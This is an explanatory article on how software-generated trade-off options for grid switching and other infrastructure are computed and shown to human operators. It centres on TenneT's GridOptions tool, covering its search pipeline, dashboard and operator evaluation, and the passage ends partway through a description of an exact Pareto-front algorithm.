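# Presenting AI-Generated Trade-Off Options to the Operators of Infrastructure

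## The control problem and what a trade-off option is

The people who run power grids, reservoirs, railways and airspace work towards conflicting goals. A larger safety margin tends to cost money or require more interventions in the network, each of which carries a small risk. Software can search through far more courses of action than a person could check by hand, and it can return several that balance the goals differently. Each of these is a trade-off option. The operator, the person in a control room who decides what happens to the network and is accountable for it, then chooses among them.

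Power grid congestion is the natural first case because a Dutch control room uses a tool of this kind, GridOptions.

### The evening before a congested day

A transmission system operator is a company that runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region, such as TenneT in the Netherlands. Congestion occurs when the power flowing through a line or transformer approaches or exceeds what the equipment can carry. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how TenneT looks for congestion a day ahead. Each evening, its operators use forecasts of the power entering and leaving the grid to check whether currents, voltages and other quantities will stay within the limits of each grid element the next day. The stretch of 110-kilovolt grid described in the paper has little spare capacity. Solar parks have been built around it because the land is cheap, and power now flows in patterns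 that are new to the operators.

Equipment can fail, so engineers check the grid both with everything working (N-0) and after a single failure (N-1). To find the N-1 loading, software removes each element in turn, recalculates the flows, and keeps the highest resulting line loading, as a percentage of the line's limit. For example, if two identical parallel lines each carry 60% of their limit and one trips, the other must carry the whole flow, so the N-1 loading is 120%. The N-1 loading for a whole day is the highest hourly value.

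The usual standard is an N-1 loading of no more than 100%. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based partly on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room, Koster (2025) writes that operators sometimes tolerate 100 to 120% for a while, knowing that certain failures during that time would cause an overload. Overhead lines allow more leeway than underground cables because they cool better. Two half-shifts are limited evidence for a general rule, but an operator may decide to accept the risk of an N-1 loading of, for example, 103%.

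A value under 100% means only that no line overheats in the failures under study. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), who use a simplified calculation called the DC approximation in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, note that voltages, dynamic stability and the settings of protection equipment need separate checks.

An operator who finds an overload normally tries switching first. Inside a substation, the lines connect to metal rails called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical nodes, and power redistributes over the remaining paths. The topology is the pattern of connections between lines and busbars at a given moment. The reference topology is the normal one, with all busbar couplers closed.

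Switching has drawbacks, even though it requires no payment to a power producer. Groeneveld and colleagues mention mechanical wear and a small risk of equipment failure or human error. Open couplers also make the network more complicated, and operators like to spend as few hours as possible away from the reference topology. Koster adds that even a routine switching action requires coordination with staff on site, because the equipment is loud and may endanger people working nearby.

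When switching is not enough, the operator turns to redispatch. Power plants in the crowded part of the grid produce less, and plants in a less strained region produce more, according to SMARD, a German site for electricity market data. The grid company compensates the producers who cut their output, and Koster notes that arranging redispatch takes time because it involves lengthy communication with outside parties. According to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*, a report by ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, grid companies in the EU spent €4.3 billion in 2024 on 60 terawatt-hours of measures against congestion, or roughly €72 per megawatt-hour. Some wear on a coupler is therefore acceptable if the switching plan avoids even part of this expense.

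Finding such a plan by hand is slow. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work for the French grid company RTE, report in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators mostly explore remedies manually, guided by experience, and then test them in a simulator. NESO, the British system operator, writes in *Network Topology Optimisation* that manual methods become harder once a plan involves two or three switching actions. The number of combinations grows quickly. A region with 30 couplers offers 30 ways to open one of them, 435 ways to open two and 4,060 ways to open three, and the operator must still decide at which hours to open them.

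### The same difficulty in other networks

Operators outside the power grid face much the same kind of trade-off. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a reservoir manager who stores water through winter and spring for the irrigation season raises the risk of floods around the lake. Hydropower and navigation add further demands. On a busy railway, making room for more trains can reduce punctuality, according to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues), written by researchers and by staff of grid, rail and air traffic companies. An air traffic supervisor who lets more aircraft into a sector, one of the regions into which controllers divide the airspace, gains capacity but increases the controllers' workload and the risk of a critical event.

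An objective is a quantity of this kind that somebody wants as small or as large as possible. Choosing the objectives is already a judgement, since a concern has to become a number before software can work with it. Groeneveld and colleagues use four, which TenneT identified as its criteria for judging a day's switching:

- the worst N-1 loading over the day;
- the largest number of extra busbars in use at any one time, which is a measure of how complicated the grid becomes;
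- the number of changes of topology;
- the number of hours away from the reference topology.

The aim is to minimize all four, but no plan is likely to be best on all of them. For example, leaving every coupler closed minimizes the last three but does nothing to reduce the overload.

### Plans and policies

The software can offer a plan or a policy. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions for a known period. For the grid, it specifies one topology for each hour of the next day (several of the papers on grid switching call this a "strategy"). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and it keeps picking actions after somebody has chosen it. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for helping people choose among computed solutions, describes a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions. A table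 can hold that mapping when there are few possible states, but when there are too many to list, a neural network or something similar represents it instead.

An operator can read a plan from midnight to midnight and object to the switch at nine o'clock. A policy determines each action only when the time comes, so the operator must judge it by how it behaved in simulations or in the past. But a plan goes out of date. One example in the survey concerns four reservoirs in the Nile basin, with a monthly release decision for each over 20 years. A plan would fix all 960 releases before anyone knows the rainfall. A policy could set each release according to the water level and the season, and would still produce a release decision in a dry year that nobody had foreseen.

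The two forms can also be combined. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, a 2025 paper on TenneT's grid, describes a method that trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), then uses the result in a short planning phase, which produces a plan for the next day in four to seven minutes.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

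With several objectives, two options may be impossible to rank. One has the lower loading, the other needs fewer switches, and arithmetic alone cannot say which is better. Some comparisons are clear, however. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, for objectives $f_1, \dots, f_K$ that are all to be minimised, option $x$ dominates option $y$ when

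$$f_k(x) \le f_k(y) \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad f_k(x) < f_k(y) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that belong to the Pareto-optimal options. Groeneveld and colleagues rightly distinguish these values from the plans themselves, since different plans can have identical values. For example, two plans may both need two switches and reach the same loading but involve different substations, and an operator may care a great deal about which ones.

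In a fictitious example with round numbers and only two objectives, the software has found five plans for one congested day.

| Plan | Switching actions | N-1 loading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 118% |
| B | 1 | 103% |
| C | 2 | 97% |
| D | 3 | 85% |
| E | 3 | 99% |

Plans C and D both dominate plan E. C needs one fewer switch than E and has a lower loading. D needs three switches, as E does, but reduces the loading to 85%. Someone who cares only about these two objectives therefore has no reason to pick E.

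The other four plans are Pareto-optimal because, for each of them, any plan with fewer switches leaves a higher loading. The Pareto front therefore consists of A (0, 118%), B (1, 103%), C (2, 97%) and D (3, 85%).

Plan C clears the overload with the fewest switches, and many people would choose it for that reason. The other plans are defensible too. C's forecast is only three percentage points below the limit, and forecasts are often wrong by more than a little. D uses one more switch than C and widens the margin to fifteen points. B uses one fewer switch than C but exceeds the limit by three points, which is well inside the range that Koster says operators sometimes tolerate. A is also within that range. Moving along the front improves one objective at the expense of the other, and the figures show the size of each trade-off but not whether it is worth making.

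### Three moments for a preference

Someone has to decide which trade-off they prefer, and Osika and colleagues distinguish whether they state that preference before, during, or after the computation.

The usual way to combine objectives before the computation is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies each objective by a weight, adds the results, and has the software find the option with the best total. Suppose that, in the example, the score is the loading in percentage points plus 5 points for every switch. Plan A scores 118, B 108, C 107, D 100 and E 114, so the software returns D. With 10 points per switch, the scores are 118, 113, 117, 115 and 129, and it returns B. Doubling the weight on switches reduces their number from three to one, but the recommended plan now leaves an overload after a failure. An operator who sees only the final recommendation could not tell how close the other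 plans came.

Hayes and colleagues object to this way of working for several reasons. Engineers adjust the weights, check the resulting behaviour, and adjust again, a process they call semi-blind because nobody surveys the options that other weights would have produced. This gives the engineers power over the decision, and they have to guess what the people in charge would want. A single score also explains very little. Someone told that B beat C by 4 points can't tell which risk somebody accepted for which saving. Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum, and when people change their minds, the software may need new training. Their case is persuasive where the weights are guesses, but weaker where a rule already exists. An instruction to clear the overload with as few switches as possible also fixes the preference in advance, and operators following it would choose C without any weights.

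If the operator expresses a preference only after the computation, the software returns A, B, C and D, and the operator chooses after seeing the consequences of each. Osika and colleagues give a psychological reason for waiting. Research suggests that people often work out their preferences only when they choose, and that the context influences the result. A person who cannot say in the abstract how many percentage points a switch is worth may still find it easy to choose between C and D.

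Operators can also express preferences while the search is under way. In re-optimisation, the operator reviews a first set of options and adds a constraint, a preference or a fact, and the software then computes a new set. For example, an operator might rule out switching at a particular substation before noon, find that the remaining plans are all too close to the limit, and then allow switching from ten o'clock. This is more demanding for both, because the software has to respond quickly and the operator has to know what to ask for.

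### Should a person choose at all?

A set of options is useful only if there is some reason for a person to make the final choice. Perhaps the most practical reason is that people may have information missing from the computation, a possibility that Viebahn and colleagues explicitly allow for at TenneT. Suppose that, of the five plans, C and D both open a coupler at a substation where a maintenance crew is working, E does not, and nobody entered the crew's schedule as data. Plan E is then the only one of the five that clears the overload and can go ahead. It had looked pointless because it was dominated, but dominance holds only for the objectives and limits that somebody included in the computation.

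Responsibility is another reason. Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that a system as critical as the grid requires coordination, accountability and a duty to explain decisions, and that only people could reasonably meet these demands at the time. They did not test this claim, but it reflects how control rooms work, and European law increasingly requires human oversight of AI. However, Koster warns that a person may be blamed for a failure they had no real control over.

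Some trade-offs also depend on values that nobody has settled in advance, such as how much risk of an overload justifies one switching action. If the company has never decided this, the person who enters a weight in a formula decides it, perhaps without noticing.

The first argument against presenting options is that operators may not have time to weigh them. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to produce it. If a line must be relieved by noon and a power plant needs three hours to respond, the decision is due by nine. Operators planning the evening before have time to consider options, and TenneT's can wait about an hour for a computation. After a railway accident, a dispatcher may have only minutes. Some tasks are already automated. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid company, describes an AI tool that decides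 how much control energy (reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) the grid needs and activates it fully automatically, while the operators keep an overview. The tool always takes the cheapest offers, which leaves little trade-off for a person to weigh.

Presenting many options also adds to operators' workload. Operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it, and Viebahn and colleagues warn that a fresh set of varied plans every day could overwhelm them. According to Osika and colleagues, a computation with five objectives may return hundreds of solutions. An operator who has no time to compare them will take the first that looks acceptable, so having the others available will make little difference to the decision.

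People are also inconsistent. Marot and colleagues want operators to stay in charge, but they list several biases that affect human decisions, including overconfidence and undue reliance on the first piece of information. Their list comes from general psychology, and they do not measure how strongly these biases affect grid operators. But if people form their preferences at the moment of choice, the same operator might choose plan C on a quiet evening and plan B at the end of a hard shift, with identical figures on the screen. A fixed set of weights would at least produce the same choice both times, although that choice could be wrong.

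## A system in use: GridOptions in the Dutch grid control room

GridOptions shows TenneT's operators a table of plans and leaves the choice to them. TenneT developed it under the Control Room of the Future programme. Congestion was already preventing new customers in a growing number of Dutch regions from getting a connection, and it was making redispatch more expensive. Maintenance regularly had to wait because equipment could not be taken out of service. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues described the first version in December 2024 in *CIGRE Science and Engineering*, a peer-reviewed journal. Six of the ten authors work for TenneT, and the others work for the French company Artelys and for TU Delft.

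How new GridOptions is depends on which tools one counts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues including Viebahn, calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. But NESO counts 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the USA where topology-optimisation software is partly developed and operational, although it considers the technology immature. The first version of GridOptions combines fast power-flow calculations with standard search methods, and machine learning appears only among the ideas for speeding it up, so the term "AI" needs some care.

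### A small part of the grid

The developers limited the first version to a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It can change only the connections inside those substations. It cannot propose switching off a line, adjusting a phase-shifting transformer (a device that steers power from one path to another) or using redispatch. At most three busbar couplers may be open at once. Each busbar must also stay connected to at least two lines or transformers, because a busbar connected by a single line is cut off if that line fails.

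Even this leaves a great many topologies. A fictitious region might have nine substations, each with one coupler and six lines. There are 25 ways to divide six lines between two busbars with at least two on each. If operators open at most three couplers, there are about 1.3 million topologies. Across 24 hourly forecasts, that makes 32 million cases, before considering possible failures. The real numbers can be much lower. In the TenneT data that Groeneveld and colleagues used for their 2026 study, each hour had roughly 20,000 to 39,000 available topologies, still far more than an operator could look at.

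GridOptions has five objectives, all to be minimised:

- the line loading with everything working (N-0);
- the N-1 loading;
- the number of moments in the day at which the topology changes;
- the number of open busbar couplers;
- the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next.

The third and fifth objectives sound alike but can rank plans differently. A plan that rearranges three substations at nine o'clock has only one moment of change, but it involves more switching than a plan that rearranges one substation at nine and puts it back at five, which has two. Groeneveld and colleagues leave the amount of switching out of their four objectives because their exact method cannot handle an objective that depends on pairs of topologies.

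The other requirements came from how the control room works. The tool had to use TenneT's own grid models and forecasts. The loadings on the operator's screen had to come from PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that operators already rely on. The developers also compared new plans with the ones operators already knew. The list of failures had to include busbars as well as lines, and the whole calculation had to finish within the hour or so that operators can wait.

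### From the forecast to 20 or 30 plans

The software starts with the grid model and the forecast power injections for each hour of the next day. It discards any topology in which a single failure would cut part of the grid off from the rest, which it can determine from the connections without calculating any flows. For each remaining permitted topology, it calculates the N-0 and N-1 loading at every hour. It uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and assumes a uniform voltage, because a full calculation of so many cases would take far too long. It also saves time by updating an existing solution instead of solving the network from scratch for each case. These updates use distribution factors, which are ratios describing how flows shift when a line fails or a busbar splits.

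There are still too many results for planning a whole day, so they go through a filter that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues call Tetris selection. For each hour, it considers only topologies that stay within the security limits, and it favours those that do so for many hours in a row. Suppose topology P is within the limits from midnight to 16:00, Q from 02:00 to 14:00, R from 15:00 to midnight, and S from 18:00 to 22:00. The filter picks P first because it lasts longest. The hours after 16:00 are then the least covered, so it picks R next. Q lasts three hours longer than R, but P already covers all of Q's hours. The process continues until every hour has a minimum number of topologies. When two last equally long, the filter can compare their loading or the number of open couplers.

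This filter builds a preference for long-lasting topologies into the tool before any operator sees a plan. Such topologies need less switching, and the developers consider them the most suitable for running a network. But the filter may drop a topology that gives excellent relief during a two-hour evening peak and keep a mediocre one that lasts all evening. If the limit is set at 100%, it also removes compromises like the topology behind plan B in the earlier example, although some operators would accept its 103% for a while.

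The next step assembles the surviving topologies into plans. The software builds a graph in which each node is one topology at one hour, and each connection between nodes carries a cost for moving from one hour to the next. Staying in the same topology costs nothing in switching but may cost more in loading. For a plan with topology $g_t$ at hour $t$, the total has roughly this form:

$$C = \sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \, c_k(g_{t-1}, g_t)$$

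Here $c_k$ is the step's cost under objective $k$, and $w_k$ is that objective's weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, then finds the plan with the lowest total. If all the weight is on switching, it returns the plan with the least switching, regardless of the loading.

The software draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the best few plans for each set, to obtain different trade-offs. It also adds "baseline" plans, which stay in one topology for the whole day. The developers chose random weights because the method is easy to build and produces results immediately. They acknowledge that it is only optimal with a very large number of draws. Some Pareto-optimal plans also cannot be found with a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

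Adding up costs over the hours can also favour a plan with a higher peak. Suppose the hourly cost were simply the loading. A plan at 90% for all 24 hours would total 2,160 points. A plan at 80% for 23 hours and 99% for one hour would total 1,939 and rank better, although its worst hour leaves almost no margin. A cost that rises steeply near the limit would reduce this effect. An operator who cares about the worst hour should check the hourly figures rather than assume that the search has minimised the peak.

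By now there are too many plans for an operator to grasp or for a full load-flow calculation. The software first clusters plans that switch between the same topologies, regardless of timing, and then groups the clusters by the substations they involve. From each group it takes the best plan for each of the five objectives, the plan with the best average, and several with the fewest moments of change. With usually four or five groups, this yields about 20 to 30 plans for the day. Grouping by substation gives the operator real alternatives, for instance when maintenance rules out one of the substations.

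PowerFactory then calculates the AC load flow for each selected plan, both with all equipment working and after each failure. This calculation includes the voltages and losses that the DC approximation leaves out. Because it comes last, the software does not search for a replacement when a plan turns out worse than expected, and the operator receives that plan with its poor figures. The developers list running AC calculations during the search as a possible extension.

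### What the operator sees

The dashboard opens on a table with a column for each hour of the day. Each plan has rows for the highest N-1 and N-0 loadings, the number of substations to change at that hour and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above a warning threshold. The default plan, "all_busbar_closed", keeps the reference topology all day. On the day that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues use as an example, it leaves N-1 overloads in a significant number of hours. An alternative that switches two substations in the morning clears the overloads in all but one hour.

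An operator who finds a plan promising can open the N-1 results for a particular hour and see which failure would load which line and by how much. Substation drawings show the altered switches in the same graphic style as TenneT's energy management system. The operators also asked for a mark on equipment that can only be switched on site. They can sort and filter the plans but cannot edit them.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three operators using the dashboard and broke their work into 20 steps. The operator decides to analyse the next day's congestion, opens the tool and selects the data. The operator then finds the overloaded hours in the overview of the default plan and opens the detailed table to see which lines are affected and how badly. If action is needed, the operator adds the alternative plans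 to the overview, identifies the best one, and checks its details in the same way. The last two steps are opening the substation drawing and reading off the switching actions.

The operators choose between trade-offs in only one of the 20 steps, "identify best strategy". The study did not examine how they made this choice, for instance whether they compared several plans or took the first one without red cells. Most of the recorded work is understanding the problem and checking a plan that already looks good.

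### A fixed list instead of fresh plans

TenneT did not deploy the full process as designed. Computing new plans every day might have kept operators waiting unacceptably long, mainly because of the DC calculations at the start and the AC calculations at the end. A new set every evening also risked overwhelming the operators with unfamiliar plans.

In its first deployment, the tool therefore used a fixed list of plans. Every business day, PowerFactory calculates how these plans would perform under the new forecast, and the dashboard displays the results. The search for plans runs offline, on data from many past days. The team updates the list less often, for example once a month, after reviewing the new plans with the operators.

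Operators can become much more familiar with the plans, because they can learn what each one does, discuss it with colleagues on a quiet day, and remember how it worked the last time. The 2025 recordings are consistent with this. Operators departed from the expected 20 steps only when they skipped the substation drawings because they already knew the switching actions. The offline search can also run for as long as necessary, and the operators have a say in what goes on the list.

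In exchange, the operator loses the assurance that the options suit the day. A plan that did well on many past days may be mediocre tomorrow, and an unlisted plan may dominate all the listed ones. The loss is probably greatest on unusual days, such as when equipment is out for maintenance or solar output follows a new pattern, which is when an operator could most use a new idea. The dashboard would show that the listed plans perform badly, but not that a better one exists.

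TenneT could measure this loss with its existing software. For each past day, the team could run the offline search on that day's forecast and compare the loading and switching of the best plans with those of the fixed list. If the gap were only one or two percentage points on most days, familiarity would justify the loss. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues give no such figures.

Computing time may become less of an obstacle. Groeneveld and colleagues can find every Pareto-optimal trade-off for one congested day in under three minutes, within set limits on switching and open couplers. That time excludes the load-flow calculations for all the topologies, which they describe as substantial, and they did not compare their results with those of GridOptions. TenneT has also been speeding up its load-flow work with a new platform that combines the open-source software PowSyBl with a TenneT system called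 ReFlow. DataCentreNews UK reports that the platform runs standard grid security processes at least ten times faster. It could shorten the wait for GridOptions results if the AC calculations can be moved to it from PowerFactory.

Faster computers don't help an operator understand a plan they have never seen before. A sensible compromise might be to keep the fixed list and add one or two new plans, clearly marked, only on days when every familiar plan leaves an overload.

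No public account of a second version seems to have appeared by October 2026. In October 2025, Koster described the tool as still in an early stage of development. Operators consult it to compare its plans with their own judgement, and information flows only from the tool to the operator. Koster's mock-up of a two-way interface is a proposal and not part of the tool in use.

### How much the plans relieve the grid

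Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that relatively simple plans, with few substations and few moments of change, can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. If these are relative reductions, a line at 110% of its limit would drop to between 99% and 88%, which would clear the overload. But in the data that Groeneveld and colleagues used, the N-1 loading in the reference topology peaked at 144.4%, and a 20% cut would still leave it at 115.5%. An operator would then need a more complicated plan, redispatch, or both.

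The 10 to 20% reduction summarizes early experience. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues do not say how many days it covers, how often the reduction was smaller, or how much redispatch the plans avoided. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often considered before, but do not show the comparison. That comparison matters more for judging the tool, because an experienced operator would not leave every coupler closed on a congested day. They announced a separate article analyzing many congested days. Until such an analysis is available, the figure is good evidence that switching can help in this part of the grid, but weak evidence of what the tool adds to the operators' own knowledge.

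The benefit also depends on the forecast. Koster watched a senior operator deal with a line whose loading rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power in the real-time system, and neither relieved the line enough. Redispatch would have taken too long to relieve it immediately, so the operator isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but sacrificed N-1 security. The operator then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution. The cause was a facility that had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was producing 70.

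A plan made the evening before could not have targeted an overload that was absent from the data. The forecasts in Koster's account run only every one to three hours, so they can be out of date even during the day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest testing plans afterwards against snapshots of the real grid. This would show how many plans that looked safe in the evening would still have been safe at noon.

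### What eight operators made of it

The user evaluation by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues covers the whole user group of eight senior operators. Each operator had an individual session in the control room, with a questionnaire about trust in AI followed by a cognitive walkthrough, in which the evaluator gives the user a series of small tasks and checks whether the user takes the right action at each point. The evaluators recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed on each of the 11 tasks.

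Three of the eight took part in a second session. The researchers gave them a few broader tasks, recorded them as they worked in their own way, and then had them rate the workload and the usability. The researchers chose two of them because they had done very well in the walkthrough, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. The third had done less well and served as a check.

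| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 |
| Trust in AI | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task results are the most solid of these. Nobody failed a task, and four operators completed all 11 without help. Two others asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Since all the users took part, the score describes the current group well. It is a weaker guide to operators who might join later, particularly any who had no part in the tool's design, because TenneT involved its operators throughout.

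The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire with ten statements. The three operators gave high marks for almost everything. They gave their lowest marks, 3 or 4 out of 5, for how well the tool is integrated. This fits Koster's description of the control room, where each operator has six personal screens and moves constantly between separate systems, so even a good tool can add another window to check.

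A workload of exactly zero, with no variation, is hard to take at face value. The operators rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, after a handful of tasks that did not involve a live grid. They were probably rating the effort of using the dashboard rather than the effort of deciding about tomorrow's grid. The results are meant as a baseline for future versions, but no later version can score below zero, so telling two good designs apart would require a more demanding test.

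Much the same applies to the perfect match with the expected steps. Almost every action in the dashboard opens a view of existing data, and only the choice of data source changes what later screens contain. With so few choices to make, three trained users will tend to follow the same route. An interface that offered more choices would probably score lower without being worse. The result is still useful because it shows that the layout causes no confusion.

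Trust was moderate. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them, and differed on how much transparency they needed. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work. The questionnaire asked about AI decision support generally, so 69.2 is not a rating of GridOptions alone. The authors leave open whether someone who starts with very little trust would gain more by using the tool.

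All of this evidence comes from people close to the tool. Viebahn is the first author of both the paper on GridOptions and the user evaluation, and he was also Koster's company mentor. Outside researchers from Linköping University took part in the evaluation, but nobody independent of TenneT has published a test. This is common for a tool used in a restricted control room and does not make the findings wrong, but operators were judging the tool in front of colleagues who had helped build it, which may have made them kinder.

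The study has other acknowledged gaps. None of the situations included a poor suggestion from the tool, so the study could not show whether an operator would notice one. No operator worked under stress or a heavy workload. The operators also made few mistakes, so there was little evidence of how they would recover from them.

These gaps affect the main argument for offering several options. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues write that showing evidence for and against a range of options, an approach called Evaluative AI, reduces both over-reliance (accepting wrong machine advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Leyli-abadi and colleagues make the same claim in almost the same words. Neither paper gives data to support it, and the evaluation could not have produced any, because it did not include wrong advice or record how often operators rejected correct advice. It also did not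 compare GridOptions with a tool that recommends a single plan.

A proper test would give operators past days where the researchers know how each plan would have turned out. On some days the plan with the best figures would be a good choice, and on others it would depend on a forecast that proved wrong or a switch that was out of service. Some sessions would show several plans and others only one, and the researchers would count how often the operators accepted a bad plan or turned down a good one. With only eight users, each would have to work through many of these past days, or TenneT would have to invite operators from other grid companies.

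## Computing plans by exact and heuristic search

An operator can choose only among the plans that the software has found, and search methods differ in what they find. The earlier example can illustrate this. Its Pareto front consists of plans A (no switching actions, 118% N-1 loading), B (one, 103%), C (two, 97%) and D (three, 85%). Plan E (three, 99%) is not on the front because C and D dominate it.

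### Many weighted sums

One way to compute a set of plans is to minimise a weighted sum of the objectives repeatedly, with different weights each time. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, a paper on a chat interface for exploring trade-offs, credits the method to Lotfi Zadeh in 1963. Each run has a single objective, so standard algorithms can solve it, and the result is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive.

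Suppose each switching action adds $w$ points to a plan's cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{loading} + w \times \text{switching actions}$$

Plan A then costs 118, B costs $103 + w$, C costs $97 + 2w$ and D costs $85 + 3w$. D is cheapest when $w$ is below 9, B when it is between 9 and 15, and A when it is above 15.

C scores lower than B only if $97 + 2w < 103 + w$, which means $w$ is below 6, and lower than D only if $97 + 2w < 85 + 3w$, which means $w$ is above 12. No weight meets both conditions, so C, the plan that clears the overload with the fewest switching actions, never has the lowest score.

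A chart of the plans makes the reason visible. A straight line from B to D passes through 94% at two switching actions, and C, at 97%, lies three points above it. A weighted sum finds only plans that a string would touch if someone pulled it tight underneath all the points. Researchers call such plans supported and plans like C unsupported. (The supported plans A, B and D form the convex coverage set, a term that matters more for policies.)

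Trying more weights does not help the software find C. If it draws $w$ at random between 0 and 20, about 45% of the draws return D, 30% return B, 25% return A and none return C. GridOptions also draws its weights at random, but it reduces the problem by keeping the best few plans for each set of weights. This can find C, which comes second whenever $w$ is below 6.

According to *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones in problems that consist of discrete choices, as grid switching does. In *Parameterized Algorithms for Computing Pareto Sets*, Könen and Röglin (2025) study such a problem in map-making, where software merges the outlines of neighbouring buildings and tries to keep both the total area and the total perimeter small. An earlier algorithm found only options that a weighted sum can reach, so they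 developed one that computes the whole front.

A cost formula that adds a fixed penalty of 10 points to every plan above 100% can make C reachable. A then costs 128 and B costs $113 + w$, while the costs of C and D are unchanged, so C has the lowest cost for any $w$ between 12 and 15.5. But somebody has to choose the penalty, and it is simpler to state the limit directly.

### A limit on one objective

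The limit method, usually called the ε-constraint method, minimises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others. Ceyhan traces it to a 1971 paper by Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer. In the example, the software looks for the plan with the fewest switching actions among those with a loading below 100%. Plans A and B do not meet this limit, and C needs fewer actions than D or E, so the first run returns C.

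Tightening the loading limit after each run produces the whole Pareto front. With no limit, the plan with the fewest switching actions is A, which has a loading of 118%. Requiring a loading below 118% gives B, below 103% gives C, and below 97% gives D. The fifth run finds no plan below 85%, so the search stops with all four Pareto-optimal plans.

If C did not exist, D and E would tie, since both meet the 100% limit with three switching actions, and the software might return E although D has a much lower loading. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the method guarantees only a weakly Pareto-optimal result, meaning that no other option is better on every objective at once. Ceyhan describes Mavrotas's 2009 remedy, which gives the other objectives a tiny weight. With 0.001 points per percentage point of loading, D would score 3.085 and E 3.099, so the software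 would return D.

A loading limit is easy to impose on a graph of topologies and hours like the one in GridOptions. For each hour, the software deletes the topologies that exceed the limit. It can still use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the fewest changes through those that remain.

The work grows with the number of objectives. With four, three need limits, and the software has to try many combinations of those limits. The work also grows with the number of points on the front, because finding each point takes at least one run. *A linear bound on the number of scalarizations* (2013) uses a standard test problem with three objectives, in which the software picks items to put in a knapsack. The front had 9 points when there were 10 items to choose from and 1,048 when there were 50.

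### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search improves a population of plans at once and needs neither weights nor limits. It starts with a varied set of plans, combines and alters them to make new ones, keeps the better plans, and repeats this for thousands of generations. It is a heuristic, so it usually finds good plans but cannot prove that it has found the best.

Groeneveld and colleagues built a search of this kind for TenneT's grid. Each member of the population is a complete plan for the day, a list of 24 topologies, one for each hour. The starting population contains a fixed number of plans for each number of topology changes and for each maximum number of extra busbars. Picking a random topology for each hour would make a poor start, because the topology would change nearly every hour and most plans would have three extra busbars, as most of the available topologies do.

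New plans come from crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two parent plans at the same two hours and swaps the middle part. A child might follow one parent until 06:00, the other until 18:00, and the first again until midnight. Crossover mostly preserves long stretches with one topology. Mutation then goes through the hours and, with a small probability, replaces each hour's topology with a random one available at that hour.

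The software uses non-dominated sorting to decide which plans to keep. It puts every plan that no other plan dominates in the first front, then puts the undominated plans among the remaining ones in the second front, and so on. In the example, A, B, C and D form the first front and E the second. The software fills the next generation one front at a time, starting with the first.

Usually only part of the last front fits. NSGA-III, the selection method that Groeneveld and colleagues used, then selects plans from that front to help keep the population spread out. It draws a fan of lines, 100 in this case, through the space of objective values and assigns each plan to the nearest line. Plans near a line with few others get priority. Without this step, the population might cluster in one region, and the operator would see many versions of the same trade-off.

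NESO lists reliably approaching the optimum as one of several strengths of heuristics that improve many candidates in parallel. It also warns that their performance can depend dramatically on settings the designer must choose, and that results may vary from run to run. Nobody can check how close such a search has come to the true Pareto front without knowing that front.

### An exact method for a day's switching

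Groeneveld and colleagues made such a check possible by computing the true front. Their block algorithm uses the four objectives introduced earlier. For a plan with topology $g_t$ at hour $t$, where $L(g,t)$ is the N-1 loading of topology $g$ at that hour, $d(g)$ is its number of extra busbars and $\tilde g$ is the reference topology, the objectives are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{worst loading} &= \max_t L(g_t, t) \\
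\text{extra busbars} &= \max_t d(g_t) \\
\text{changes} &= \text{number of hours } t \ge 1 \text{ with } g_t \ne g_{t-1} \\
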